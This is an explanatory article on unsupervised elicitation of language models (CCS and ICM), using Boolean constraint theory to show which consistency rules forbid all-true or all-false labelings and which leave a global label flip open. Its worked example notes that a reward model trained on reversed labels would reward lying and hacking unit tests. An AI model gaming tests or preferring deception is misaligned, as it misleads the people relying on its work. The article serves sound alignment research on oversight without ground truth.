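# Which logical constraints rule out constant labelings and which leave symmetries

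## What does it mean to label statements by coherence alone?

Unsupervised elicitation methods get a language model to sort statements into true and false without being given the right answers. They rely on coherence, which means they look for labels that do not contradict one another. Some also look for labels that a model can predict from one another. Researchers then use the labels in place of human judgments, as training data or as example answers in a prompt.

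Coherence is a weaker requirement than truth. Some rules allow every statement to be labeled true, or every statement to be labeled false, without contradiction, and others can be satisfied even when every label is wrong. We can use elementary logic to determine which rules allow which of these labelings before running any model.

### Why label without ground truth

Ground truth means labels from a trusted source outside the model, such as an answer key or a competent judge. For most training, people are that source. They write sample answers or mark the better of two responses, and developers train the model on the result. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) described two problems with this approach. A model trained to imitate human text may reproduce common misconceptions, and a model trained to produce text people rate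 highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. They attributed both problems to the training objective, not to a lack of ability in the model, so they did not expect larger models alone to fix them.

The problem gets worse as models become more capable than the people who check them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) simulates this situation with a task that has known answers and on which models far outperform people. Each item was a pair of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the task was to pick the man's. Five recruited annotators reached about 60% accuracy on the test items and 53.8% on the training items, where chance is 50%. Their labels were nevertheless perfectly consistent with one another, which shows that a set of labels can satisfy every logical rule imposed on it and still be barely better than chance.

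Another way around weak human judgment is to train a model on easy tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of both kinds in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Unsupervised elicitation is the more radical approach because it uses no correct labels, even for easy tasks.

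In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the information needed to label statements this way is already in the pretrained model, which has learned to predict large amounts of text but has had no further training on the task. On their account, the search for coherent labels adds no supervision. It uses regularities that the model learned from human writing, and it should succeed when those regularities approximate the process that generates the right answers well. If they approximate it poorly, the labels may be coherent but wrong.

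Wen and colleagues used this approach to train a reward model (a model that scores another model's outputs during training) without human labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends the same algorithm to survey answers and preferences that vary by persona, where a label represents what suits a particular persona rather than a fact about the world.

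All these experiments used tasks with known answers, so the researchers could check whether the labels were accurate. In the intended applications, nobody can check them. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method may then fail silently until it fails catastrophically, which is a good reason to work out in theory what the constraints guarantee.

### Statements, labelings and constraints

Here, a *statement* is any claim that can be labeled True or False. In the datasets of Wen and colleagues, one statement is that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston, another gives a solution to a school math problem, and a third is that response A to a request is more helpful and harmless than response B.

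A *labeling* is an assignment of True or False to every statement in a dataset, so changing the label of one statement produces a different labeling. A dataset of n statements has 2ⁿ labelings. That is 16 for four statements, and a 771-digit number for the 2,560 statements in one of the training sets that Wen and colleagues used.

A *constraint* is a rule that lists the permitted combinations of labels on a few linked statements, without specifying which statements are true. For example, a person who cannot solve a mathematics problem can still see that two proposed solutions end in different numbers, so at most one is right. In practice, the link usually comes from how the dataset is organized. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes data points that carry identifiers indicating which combinations of labels are logically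 possible. A program can apply such a rule without reading the statements.

A *surviving labeling* is one that satisfies every constraint imposed on the dataset. *Logical consistency* is a matter of degree, so a labeling that violates two constraints is less consistent than one that violates none.

Two more terms describe what can go wrong. A *constant labeling* gives every statement the same label, so each dataset has exactly two, all-true and all-false. A *global flip* reverses every label. Flipping twice restores the original, and no labeling is its own flip, so the 2ⁿ labelings of n statements form 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs. The two constant labelings are one such pair, and the correct labeling is paired with the one that gets every statement wrong.

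### Two methods: CCS and ICM

Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in 2022. It starts with yes-or-no questions and a model's activations, the internal numerical states that the model computes when it processes each question, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". CCS uses these to train a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that a statement is true. The probe can then answer new questions. The constraint in CCS is the *negation pair*, two statements that must get opposite labels. A second term in the training objective pushes the probe away from giving both statements a probability of one half.

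Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the algorithm of Wen and colleagues, takes unlabeled statements, a pretrained model and a rule for spotting contradictory labels, and returns a label for each statement. It searches for a labeling with high logical consistency and high *mutual predictability*. To compute mutual predictability, ICM takes the log-probability that the model assigns to each statement's label when shown all the other labels, and sums these over the statements. The logical constraints are simple. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be true, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

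CCS works on activations, while ICM works on the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "True" and "False". CCS also has no counterpart to mutual predictability in this sense. In both methods, the logical rules specify only relations between labels, not which label a particular statement should have.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog summary of the ICM work, that the algorithm still needs human input such as a task description, because it gives only limited control over how the resulting model behaves. Someone has to choose the statements and decide that they will use the word "harmless" rather than, say, "amusing".

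### Four statements and sixteen labelings

Wen and colleagues illustrate their method with a dataset small enough to work through by hand. It has two comparisons, each stated in both orders:

- x₁: lying is more harmless than honesty
- x₂: honesty is more harmless than lying
- x₃: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code
- x₄: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests

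(Unit tests are short programs that check whether a piece of code does its job. To hack them is to make them pass without doing the job.)

Each statement xᵢ has a label yᵢ. The two negation pairs give the constraints y₁ ≠ y₂ and y₃ ≠ y₄. Each pair can be labeled True–False or False–True, independently of the other, so 2 × 2 = 4 of the 16 labelings satisfy both constraints.

| x₁ lying over honesty | x₂ honesty over lying | x₃ hacking over correct code | x₄ correct code over hacking | What the labeling amounts to |
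|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | True | the intended labeling |
| True | False | True | False | its global flip |
| False | True | True | False | right about lying, reversed about code |
| True | False | False | True | reversed about lying, right about code |

Wen and colleagues put the rule in words as "cannot both be True" but then write it as an inequality, which is stricter. Under the wording alone, both statements of a pair could also be false, as they would be if the two options were equally harmless. Each pair would then have three permitted combinations, and 3 × 3 = 9 labelings would survive instead of 4. The inequality assumes that there are no ties. The example needs that assumption to get down to four labelings, and the table also uses it.

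With the four survivors in view, it becomes possible to separate three failures that the phrase "wrong labels" would run together.

The table contains no constant labeling because both all-true and all-false break the constraints. All-true puts lying above honesty and honesty above lying, which breaks the first constraint, and it breaks the second in the same way. All-false also breaks both. If the constraints had allowed all-true, it would have been right about x₂ and x₄ and wrong about the rest. That score of one half is uninformative, because all-true gets it on any dataset that states each comparison in both orders, barring ties. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to give the same verdict regardless of the responses.

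The second row of the table shows the reversed labeling. It is wrong about all four statements, and a reward model trained on it would reward lying and test-hacking. It still contains as much information as the intended labeling, because anyone who knew that the labeling was either wholly right or wholly reversed could use the right label of one statement to recover the other three. Burns and colleagues met this problem with CCS, whose training objective does not specify which side of the probe means "true". In their evaluations, they scored the predictions both ways and kept the higher accuracy. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the probe has divided the statements correctly, but it chooses the direction using the correct labels, which would not be available in a real application.

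The mixed labelings in the last two rows are harder to repair. A reward model trained on the third row would prefer honesty to lying, but it would also prefer hacked tests to correct code. The third row labels two of the four statements correctly, the same score as all-true. A global flip does not help, because it turns the third row into the fourth, which is also right about two, so scoring the labels both ways round would give 50% each time. One trusted label would not be enough either. Knowing that honesty is more harmless than lying settles the first pair but not the second, because no constraint connects lying to unit tests.

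That connection has to come from the model. Wen and colleagues claim that x₂ and x₄ are mutually predictable given what the model has learned about harmlessness, so their labels tend to go together, which counts against the mixed labelings. They also claim that labeling both True is more likely than labeling both False, which favors the intended labeling over its flip. Neither claim follows from the constraints, which treat all four rows alike. The example is an illustration, and Wen and colleagues give no measured probabilities for these four statements. A model that had learned a different meaning of "harmless" could rank the rows differently.

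We can ask two questions about each constraint. Does a constant labeling satisfy it? If a labeling satisfies it, does the flipped labeling also satisfy it?

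## Which constraints forbid labeling everything true or everything false?

A constraint allows a constant labeling if giving every statement it links that same label produces a combination the constraint permits. A negation pair permits only True–False and False–True. Labeling both statements True gives True–True, and labeling both False gives False–False, so a negation pair forbids both constant labelings.

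The *substitution test* checks whether a constraint allows the combination of values that a constant labeling produces. There is only one such combination per constraint, so the test takes one lookup however many statements the constraint links.

A dataset allows the all-false labeling exactly when every constraint allows all the statements it covers to be false, and likewise for all-true. A single constraint can therefore rule out a constant labeling for the whole dataset, whatever the other constraints allow. Different constraints can also rule out the two constant labelings. For example, suppose two statements cannot both be true and two others cannot both be false. The first constraint rules out all-true but allows all-false, and the second does the reverse, so neither labeling satisfies both constraints.

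### Schaefer's 0-valid and 1-valid relations

Computer science already has names for these properties. A satisfiability problem asks whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a given list of constraints. In 1978 Thomas Schaefer classified such problems by the kinds of constraint they use. If we write 0 for False and 1 for True, a constraint is *0-valid* if it is satisfied when all its variables are 0, and *1-valid* if it is satisfied when they are all 1.

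Schaefer proved that six classes of constraints give problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Every other set of constraints gives an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Two of the six classes are trivial. Setting every variable to false solves the problem if every constraint is 0-valid, and setting every variable to true solves it if every constraint is 1-valid.

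That makes it easy to tell whether a solution exists, but it is a problem for anyone who wants informative labels, because at least one solution ignores what the statements are about.

Constraints can forbid both constant labelings without making the search hard. Negation pairs forbid both and belong to one of the other easy classes. But requiring exactly one true statement in each group of three gives an NP-complete problem, and so does requiring that the three labels are not all equal. The difficulty arises when a statement belongs to several groups. The rules that Wen and colleagues state for ICM link only answers to the same question, or the two orders of the same comparison. These groups do not overlap, so a program can satisfy each one separately.

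### Verdicts for seven constraints

In the table, T means True and F means False. Where a constraint can apply to a group of any size, the example uses a group of three, but the verdicts are the same for any group of two or more.

| Constraint | Permitted combinations | All-true | All-false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation pair | TF, FT | forbidden | forbidden |
| Mutual exclusion (at most one is true) | FFF, TFF, FTF, FFT | forbidden | allowed |
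| At-least-one | TTT, TTF, TFT, FTT, TFF, FTF, FFT | allowed | forbidden |
| Exactly-one | TFF, FTF, FFT | forbidden | forbidden |
| Not-all-equal | TTF, TFT, FTT, TFF, FTF, FFT | forbidden | forbidden |
| Equality | TT, FF | allowed | allowed |
| Implication (if the first is true, so is the second) | TT, FT, FF | allowed | allowed |

Mutual exclusion forbids labeling everything true but still allows labeling everything false. The all-false labeling satisfies every mutual exclusion constraint, however many the dataset contains and however large the groups are. Ruling it out requires a different constraint, one that makes at least one label true.

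Equality and implication constraints don't rule out labeling everything true or everything false. Implications are easy to find in ordinary text. For example, "San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston" implies "San Francisco gets less rainfall than Boston". But a researcher could collect any number of these implications, and both constant labelings would still satisfy all of them.

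Writing out the combinations a rule permits is a safer way to classify it than going by its grammar. "If A is true, B is false" permits TF, FT and FF, so it is a mutual exclusion constraint, although it is worded as an implication. "If A is false, B is true" permits TT, TF and FT, so it is an at-least-one constraint.

Chen's *A Rendezvous of Logic, Complexity, and Algebra* lists constraints on three variables that each exclude one of the eight combinations. Excluding FFF requires at least one variable to be true, so it forbids labeling everything false. Excluding TTT forbids labeling everything true, as mutual exclusion does, but is a weaker constraint because two of the three variables may still be true. Excluding a mixed combination such as TFF allows both constant labelings.

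### "Not both true" and "opposite labels"

Wen and colleagues introduce logical consistency into ICM partly to block labelings that give every data point the same label. For comparisons, they require asymmetry, which means that the two orders of a pair cannot both be labeled True. By the substitution test, this rule as stated forbids labeling everything true but allows labeling everything false.

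In the worked example, only the inequality y₁ ≠ y₂ rules out constant labelings. It adds the assumption that there are no ties, so the two statements cannot both be false. This assumption removes five labelings from the example, including the all-false one.

The assumption holds by construction in the author-gender task, where only one post in each pair is by a man. It can fail when comparing responses to a request, because two responses can be equally helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues set the correct labels for the test portion of Alpaca, their dataset of such responses, by majority vote among four people, and four votes can split evenly. A researcher can still require a winner in every comparison, which rules out labeling everything false but makes some labels arbitrary where the responses really are tied.

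ICM's procedures for repairing contradictions give some indication of which rule it needs, though the main version would work with either. It takes a contradictory pair, lists the consistent ways to label it, and keeps the one with the highest score. That list has three entries under "not both true", including False–False, and two under "opposite labels".

A variant for larger datasets uses a simpler repair. In each linked group, it keeps the label the model is most confident about and changes the others to be consistent with it. If that label is True, the other statement in a comparison must be False under both rules. If it is False, the other statement must be True under "opposite labels" but can have either label under "not both true", so the second rule does not determine the repair. The simpler repair therefore fits the inequality ("opposite labels") better than the rule in words ("not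 both true"). This suggests that the experiments used the inequality, but does not establish it.

The formulas also leave the question open, because they use ICM's function c inconsistently. This function returns 0 or 1 for a pair of labeled statements. The overall score subtracts the sum of these values as a penalty, so 1 must mean a contradiction, but the simpler repair chooses the label with the highest value of c, so there 1 must mean agreement.

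Wen and colleagues released their code, and Shrivastava and colleagues ran it while trying to reproduce the results. Shrivastava and colleagues describe Alpaca data in which each comparison appears in both orders. Their own simpler methods label the statement the model scores higher True and the other False, so even a model that leans heavily toward "True" or "False" ends up with one of each in every pair. This is only indirect evidence about the released code, because the rule they describe is from their own methods. They explicitly attribute a rule to Wen and colleagues only for TruthfulQA, a dataset of answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. That rule differs from the published one because it groups answers by their correct labels.

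### Several answers to one question

Ruling out both constant labelings is harder for GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems for which Wen and colleagues sampled several solutions per problem from language models. Their rule is that two solutions cannot both be labeled True if their final answers differ. Suppose that three solutions to a problem end in 12, 15 and 20. At most one is right, so they are mutually exclusive. Labeling all three True breaks the rule, but labeling all three False does not. Every constraint of this form allows all-false, so the whole dataset can be labeled False without violating any of them.

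In the version that Shrivastava and colleagues enforce, they find, for each problem, the solution that the model scores highest for truth. If that score is above zero, they label that solution and any tied with it True, and the rest False. Otherwise, they label every solution to that problem False. A model that scores every solution at or below zero would therefore produce all-false labels without breaking a rule.

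With comparisons, excluding ties was enough to rule out labeling everything false. The corresponding premise here would be that at least one sampled solution is right, which may be untrue. If every sample is wrong, the premise would forbid the correct labels. It does hold in the GSM8K test set, where the replicators report that each problem has exactly two solutions, one right and one wrong, but knowing this already requires some information from the answer key.

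The replicators' other rule for GSM8K, that solutions with the same final answer must get the same label, is an equality constraint, so it rules out neither constant labeling. Wen and colleagues counted a solution as correct only after checking its intermediate steps as well as its answer, so two solutions with the same answer could deserve different labels. The rule would then exclude the correct labeling while still allowing all-false.

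For TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues apply the same kind of rule to any two different answers to a question, so labeling every answer false is again allowed. The rule also looks too strict for some of the questions. For example, one of their sample questions asks for some cities that get less rainfall than Boston, which has many right answers.

ICM has a further obstacle, because c examines only two statements at a time. Suppose we know that exactly one of three solutions is right, but not which one. A check on the first two must permit False–False, since the third may be right. The same is true of the other two pairs, so all-false passes all three checks even though it contradicts what we know. No set of pairwise rules can keep all three possibilities open and also forbid all-false.

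One way around this is to match each claim that a solution is correct with an added claim that the same solution is incorrect. The two claims form a negation pair, which forbids both constant labelings and needs only a pairwise check. This does not assume that any sampled solution is right. CCS gets its negation pairs in much the same way.

### Both statements have to be in the data

A constraint can only rule out labelings of statements that the dataset contains. Suppose we keep two of the four statements in the earlier example:

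- x₁: lying is more harmless than honesty
- x₃: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code

Each comparison now appears in only one order. Asymmetry still holds logically, but there is no pair to apply it to. All four labelings of x₁ and x₃ therefore remain allowed, including the two constant ones.

If we keep x₂ and x₄ instead, the constraints again allow both constant labelings, but now all-true is the intended one, because both statements put the better option, honesty or correct code, first. So a constant labeling can be correct. If every comparison appears in both orders and there are no ties, exactly half of the statements are true, so we can safely forbid constant labelings.

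The same issue arises while ICM runs, because it labels statements one at a time and can only check those it has already labeled. Wen and colleagues suggest starting from about 8 randomly labeled examples. Their Alpaca training set has 2,048 statements. If these form 1,024 complete pairs, the chance that 8 random statements include both members of any pair is about 1.4%, so in nearly every run the starting labels could all be the same without breaking a constraint.

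ICM compensates by raising the chance that it next picks a statement linked to one it has already labeled. Wen and colleagues give a factor of 100 as an example. With 8 labeled statements from different pairs, this would raise the chance that the next unlabeled statement completes a pair from about 0.4% to about 28%. The variant for larger datasets splits the data into parts and keeps linked statements in the same part.

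Linked statements may also be missing when someone uses the finished classifier. Shrivastava and colleagues chose not to enforce consistency on test items when comparing methods, because a real application might supply only one answer to each question.

### Nearly constant labelings

Constraints that rule out a constant labeling may still allow nearly constant ones. Suppose a dataset of n statements contains m negation pairs, with no statement in more than one pair, and has no other constraints. Each pair has one True and one False statement, so every allowed labeling has at least m statements labeled True and at least m labeled False, while the remaining n − 2m can take any labels.

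If only one pair is present among 2,048 statements, a labeling can mark 2,047 of them True and one False. It passes every check and is about as useless as all-true. A less extreme case could easily arise by accident. If someone drew 256 statements at random from 1,024 complete pairs, without keeping the pairs together, the sample would contain about 16 complete pairs on average. A labeling with 240 True and 16 False would then pass. If the sample were instead 128 complete pairs, every labeling that passed would have 128 True and 128 False.

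Group size also matters. In a group of ten statements, nine True labels and one False satisfy a not-all-equal constraint, as do nine False and one True. An exactly-one constraint requires nine False labels in each group, so the correct labeling is 90% False. Mutual exclusion requires at least nine False labels, so it also allows all ten to be False. If every group contains one true statement, labeling everything False satisfies mutual exclusion and is 90% accurate, but it identifies none of the true statements.

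## Which constraints still hold when every label is reversed?

A constraint is *flip-closed* if reversing all the labels in any combination it permits gives another combination it permits. You can test a constraint by listing its permitted combinations, swapping T (true) and F (false) in each, and comparing the two lists. A negation pair permits TF and FT. Reversing them gives FT and TF, the same list in a different order, so it is flip-closed. An exactly-one constraint on three statements permits TFF, FTF and FFT. Reversing TFF gives FTT, which has two true statements, so this constraint is not flip-closed.

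Computer scientists study this property alongside 0-validity and 1-validity. Jansen and Verhaegh (2026), in *Search-space Reduction for Boolean MinCSPs via Essential Constraints*, call such constraints *complementive*. *Equivalence and Isomorphism for Boolean Constraint Satisfaction* gives "C-closed" as another name.

### Surviving labelings in reversed pairs

Suppose every constraint on a dataset is flip-closed, and take any surviving labeling. Each constraint permits the combination of labels on the statements it links and, because it is flip-closed, also permits the reversed combination. The flipped labeling therefore survives too. No labeling is its own flip, so the surviving labelings come in pairs, each containing a labeling and its flip.

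Each statement is True in one labeling of each pair and False in the other, so it is True in exactly half of the surviving labelings. Böhler, Creignou and colleagues (2010), in *Complexity classifications for different equivalence and audit problems for Boolean circuits*, call a variable *frozen* if it has the same value in every solution. Flip-closed constraints never freeze a statement. However many of these constraints there are, no valid argument from them can conclude "this statement is true", because the statement would have to be True in every surviving labeling.

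Flip-closed constraints can still relate the labels of different statements. If A and B must differ, and B and C must differ, then A and C must have the same label. But any relation that follows from flip-closed constraints is also flip-closed, because if a combination of labels occurs in one surviving labeling, the reversed combination occurs in another. Deriving further constraints from them therefore cannot break the symmetry.

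The same limit applies to any procedure that uses only the constraints. Its input is the same whether a labeling or its flip is correct, so any basis for choosing between them has to come from somewhere else, such as the model.

### How much each simple constraint breaks the flip

Constraints that are not flip-closed differ in how often they forbid the reversal of a combination they permit. The table lists these combinations.

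| Constraint | Permitted combinations with a forbidden reversal | Flip-closed |
|---|---|---|
| Negation pair | none | yes |
| Equality | none | yes |
| Not-all-equal | none | yes |
| Implication | FT | no |
| At-least-one, three statements | TTT | no |
| Mutual exclusion, two statements | FF | no |
| Mutual exclusion, three statements | FFF, TFF, FTF, FFT (all of them) | no |
| Exactly-one, three statements | TFF, FTF, FFT (all of them) | no |

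An implication rules out the reversed labels only when its first statement is false and its second is true. In the earlier example, "San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston" implies "San Francisco gets less rainfall than Boston". If both statements are true, the reversed labels are both False, which also satisfies the implication.

To find the labelings that still hold when reversed, we can require both a labeling and its complement to satisfy the constraint. *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi, 2025) applies this test to clauses, which are constraints that require at least one of several conditions to hold. It defines a clause as *NAE-satisfied* (for "not all equal") if both an assignment and its complement satisfy it. The same requirement turns an implication into an equality constraint, and "not both true" into a negation pair. No labeling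 of three mutually exclusive statements meets it, because three labels cannot include at most one True and at most one False.

The comparison rule that Wen and colleagues use for ICM can be read in two ways. If it requires two responses to get opposite labels, it is flip-closed. If it only forbids labeling both orders of a comparison true, the flip of a labeling still satisfies it as long as the labeling picks a winner in every pair. When there are no ties, the reversed truth therefore satisfies the rule under either reading.

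Reversing the correct labels breaks a constraint when a problem's solutions give three or more different answers. In the earlier example of solutions ending in 12, 15 and 20, suppose that 15 is right. The correct labels are False, True, False. Reversing them labels both 12 and 20 True, which breaks the rule that two different answers cannot both be true. The reversal would break this rule even if all three solutions were wrong. If a problem has only two solutions, one right and one wrong, the reversed labels still satisfy the rule.

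A single group of three different answers rules out reversing every label in a dataset. It does not rule out a labeling that gets this group right and reverses every other label, unless further constraints connect the group to the other statements.

Reversing every label turns all-true into all-false and vice versa, so a flip-closed constraint must allow both labelings or forbid both. Mutual exclusion forbids all-true but allows all-false, so it is not flip-closed. The asymmetry that makes it allow all-false also helps it exclude the correct labeling with every label reversed.

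### Statements built from other statements

A dataset can also contain compound statements, whose truth depends on other statements in the dataset. For example, C might be the statement "A and B are both true". The constraint is then that C is labeled true exactly when A and B are both labeled true. This doesn't require A and B to be true, because C may be false.

In general, let z be a statement whose label is a function f of the labels x₁, …, xₙ. Each choice of input labels permits exactly one label for z, namely f(x₁, …, xₙ). All three properties of the constraint can be read off from f:

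- The constraint allows all-false exactly when f(0, …, 0) = 0.
- It allows all-true exactly when f(1, …, 1) = 1.
- It is flip-closed exactly when reversing all the inputs always reverses the output, so that f(¬x₁, …, ¬xₙ) = ¬f(x₁, …, xₙ).

A function with the third property is called *self-dual*. Reversing a permitted combination gives the inputs ¬x₁, …, ¬xₙ and the output ¬f(x₁, …, xₙ). For those inputs, the constraint permits only the output f(¬x₁, …, ¬xₙ), so the reversed combination is permitted exactly when the two outputs are equal.

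| Compound statement | All-false | All-true | Self-dual, so flip-closed | Input cases in which the reversal is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT: "A is false" | forbidden | forbidden | yes | 2 of 2 |
| AND: "A and B are both true" | allowed | allowed | no | 2 of 4 |
| OR: "at least one of A and B is true" | allowed | allowed | no | 2 of 4 |
| XOR: "exactly one of A and B is true" | allowed | forbidden | no | 0 of 4 |
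| NAND: "A and B are not both true" | forbidden | forbidden | no | 2 of 4 |
| Majority: "at least two of A, B and C are true" | allowed | allowed | yes | 8 of 8 |

A two-input XOR constraint always fails when every label in a correct labeling is reversed. Reversing A and B does not change whether they differ, so the correct label of "exactly one of A and B is true" stays the same, but the global flip reverses it. Three-input XOR is true when an odd number of its inputs are true. Reversing all three inputs reverses the output, so the constraint still holds after a global flip. Böhler and colleagues place this function in the self-dual class.

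The three properties correspond to three of the five classes that the logician Emil Post identified in his 1941 classification of Boolean functions. Böhler and colleagues call functions with the first two properties 0-reproducing and 1-reproducing. The other two classes are the monotone functions, whose output never changes from 1 to 0 when an input changes from 0 to 1, and the affine functions, which are XORs of some of the inputs, possibly negated.

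*On the complexity of the clone membership problem* (2019) characterizes the self-dual functions as those that preserve the graph of negation, {01, 10}, which contains exactly the combinations that a negation pair permits. This means that if we apply a self-dual function to the first members of several negation pairs, and then to the second members, the two results are also opposite.

Each of Post's classes is closed under composition, so combining self-dual functions gives only more self-dual functions. Any statement built from NOT and three-way majority, however elaborate, preserves the symmetry under reversing every label. Post also showed that a set of connectives can express every Boolean function exactly when, for each of the five classes, it includes a connective outside that class. Such a set must therefore include a connective that is not self-dual. NAND is outside all five classes,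 so it can express every Boolean function by itself.

### A, B and "A and B"

The constraint on "and" sometimes fails when every label is reversed. Suppose we label two unrelated statements A and B, their conjunction "A and B", and the negations of all three. The labels of A and B determine the other four through negation and the meaning of "and", so four labelings satisfy these constraints.

| A | B | A and B | not A | not B | not (A and B) | Does the flip survive? |
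|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | F | F | F | yes, as the last row |
| T | F | F | F | T | T | no |
| F | T | F | T | F | T | no |
| F | F | F | T | T | T | yes, as the first row |

If A, B and "A and B" are all true, reversing every label makes them all false, which is also consistent, and vice versa. If only A is true, reversing the labels makes A false, B true and "A and B" true, which is impossible. Reversal fails in the same way if only B is true. The conjunction therefore rules out reversing the true labels if and only if exactly one of A and B is true.

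The more conjunctions a dataset has, the less likely it is that all their constraints still hold when every true label is reversed. Suppose a dataset has ten conjunctions, each joining a separate pair of basic statements, and each basic statement is independently true with probability one half. The constraints all hold after the reversal only if the two statements in every pair have the same truth value, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

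The conjunctions exclude a labeling that reverses the basic and compound statements together, but they place no restriction on the basic statements themselves. If the second row is the true labeling, the third row also satisfies the constraints, even though it mislabels both A and B. It differs from the exact flip only in labeling the conjunction correctly. In any dataset whose basic statements are otherwise unconstrained, reversing all of their labels and then recomputing the labels of the compound statements gives a labeling that satisfies every constraint.

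Constraints that still hold when every label is reversed can be useful if there is separate evidence about the labels of compound statements. Burns and colleagues describe how to use such evidence to find which side of a CCS probe means "true". Suppose the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, so that one is true and the other is false. Their conjunction must then be false, and their disjunction ("at least one is true") must be true, so the probe's false side is the one where it puts the conjunction. This procedure needs no correct labels, but it needs a model that can represent whether a conjunction is true. Burns and colleagues say it is possible in principle but report no experiment testing it.

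If the probe puts both statements on the same side, their conjunction and disjunction belong there too, whichever side is true, so neither shows which side that is. XOR would work whether the statements are on the same side or not, because "Exactly one of these is true" is false for two statements on the same side and true for two on opposite sides. But the method would then depend on the model being able to represent XOR, which may be harder for it than representing a conjunction.

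ICM cannot impose the full meaning of "and" directly, because its consistency function checks only two statements at a time. It could impose the implications from "A and B" to A and to B. These allow one extra combination, in which A and B are both true but their conjunction is false. They still exclude the reversal of the true labels when exactly one of A and B is true, because the reversal makes the conjunction true and one of its parts false.

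### Reversing a ranking

Several constraints can be flip-closed together even if none of them is flip-closed alone. Comparisons among three items a, b and c, with no ties, are an example. Labeling the statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a" gives eight possible orientations, which form four reversed pairs.

| a beats b, b beats c, c beats a | Order, best first | Reversed labels | Order, best first |
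|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | a, b, c | FFT | c, b, a |
| TFF | a, c, b | FTT | b, c, a |
| FTF | b, a, c | TFT | c, a, b |
| TTT | none (a cycle) | FFF | none (a cycle) |

Suppose there are no ties, and label each of the statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a" true (T) or false (F). Six of the eight possible labelings are rankings, and the other two, TTT and FFF, are cycles. The transitivity rule "if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c" excludes TTT but allows its reversal, FFF, so the rule is not flip-closed. Transitivity also includes the rule "if a beats c and c beats b, then a beats b", which excludes FFF. Together, the two rules amount to a not-all-equal constraint on the three statements, which is flip-closed.

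Transitivity still holds when every comparison is reversed, for any number of items, because reading a ranking from bottom to top gives another ranking. Enforcing every transitivity rule can remove contradictory preferences from a set of comparisons, but it cannot determine which end of the ranking is best. A model that consistently ranked responses from most to least harmful would satisfy all the rules.

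Reversing every label makes a labeling inconsistent if it contains a tie. If a and b are equally good, "a beats b" and "b beats a" are both false. Reversing these labels makes both true, which no ranking allows.

Replacing a statement with its negation can change whether the constraints allow constant labelings, but not whether they are flip-closed. For example, if we replace "c beats a" with "a beats c", the ranking a, b, c makes all three statements true, and its reversal makes all three false. The constraints now allow both constant labelings, although they describe the same six rankings as before. Flip-closure doesn't change under any such replacement, because we get the same result whether we swap that statement's label before or after reversing all the labels.

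### Tautologies and other fixed labels

Some labels are known in advance. A tautology, such as "It is raining or it is not raining", is true whatever the facts are, so the constraint on it permits only the label True. If a labeling satisfies this constraint, reversing every label violates it, because the tautology would then be labeled False.

If the other constraints still hold when every label is reversed, fixing one label keeps exactly one labeling from each reversed pair. For example, three items have six possible rankings. Fixing "a beats b" as True leaves the three that place a above b, and no two of these are reversals of each other.

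How far the effect spreads depends on the links. Let t be a statement whose label is fixed as True:

- An equality constraint between t and A fixes A as True, and a negation pair fixes it as False.
- A not-all-equal constraint on t, A and B becomes "A and B are not both true", which is mutual exclusion and no longer flip-closed.
- The majority of t, A and B is true exactly when at least one of A and B is true, so the self-dual majority function turns into OR.
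- A statement with no chain of constraints connecting it to t is unaffected.

Every constraint that is not flip-closed can be rewritten as a flip-closed constraint with one fixed label. The new constraint includes an extra statement t. It permits each original combination when t is True and the reversal of each original combination when t is False. The new constraint is flip-closed, and fixing t as True gives back the original. The original therefore adds information about which label means "true" to a flip-closed constraint.

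A related lemma in *CSPs with Few Alien Constraints* (2024) concerns problems whose constraints are all flip-closed except for some fixed labels. It shows how to replace the fixed labels with a single negation pair of statements, t and f. The statement t replaces every label fixed as True, and f replaces every label fixed as False. If a solution makes t False and f True, reversing every label gives another solution in which t and f have the intended labels.

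A tautology such as "A or not A" cannot by itself establish whether the factual statement A is true, because the tautology is true either way. Tautologies are more useful for interpreting a probe. If the probe uses the same internal feature for tautologies as for factual statements, the side where it puts tautologies should be the true side. That condition is an assumption about the model, which the logical constraints do not guarantee.

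### Training a probe on many related events

CCS leaves the direction open because its training objective treats a consistent probe and its reversal alike. Let q be the probability that the probe gives a statement, and q′ the probability it gives the negation. For each pair, CCS minimizes

(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)².

Replacing q with 1 − q and q′ with 1 − q′ leaves the first term unchanged, and it leaves the second unchanged whenever q and q′ sum to 1. A perfect probe and its reversal therefore both score zero.

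Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, proposed training probes on many related events instead of only a statement and its negation. They call a set of probabilities *coherent* if some single probability distribution could produce all of them, and they measure incoherence as the distance to the nearest coherent set. If distance is measured as twice the squared difference, the incoherence of a statement and its negation is exactly the first term of the CCS objective. The same definition extends to conjunctions, disjunctions and several phrasings of one claim, and to several probes at once, each on a different layer of the model.

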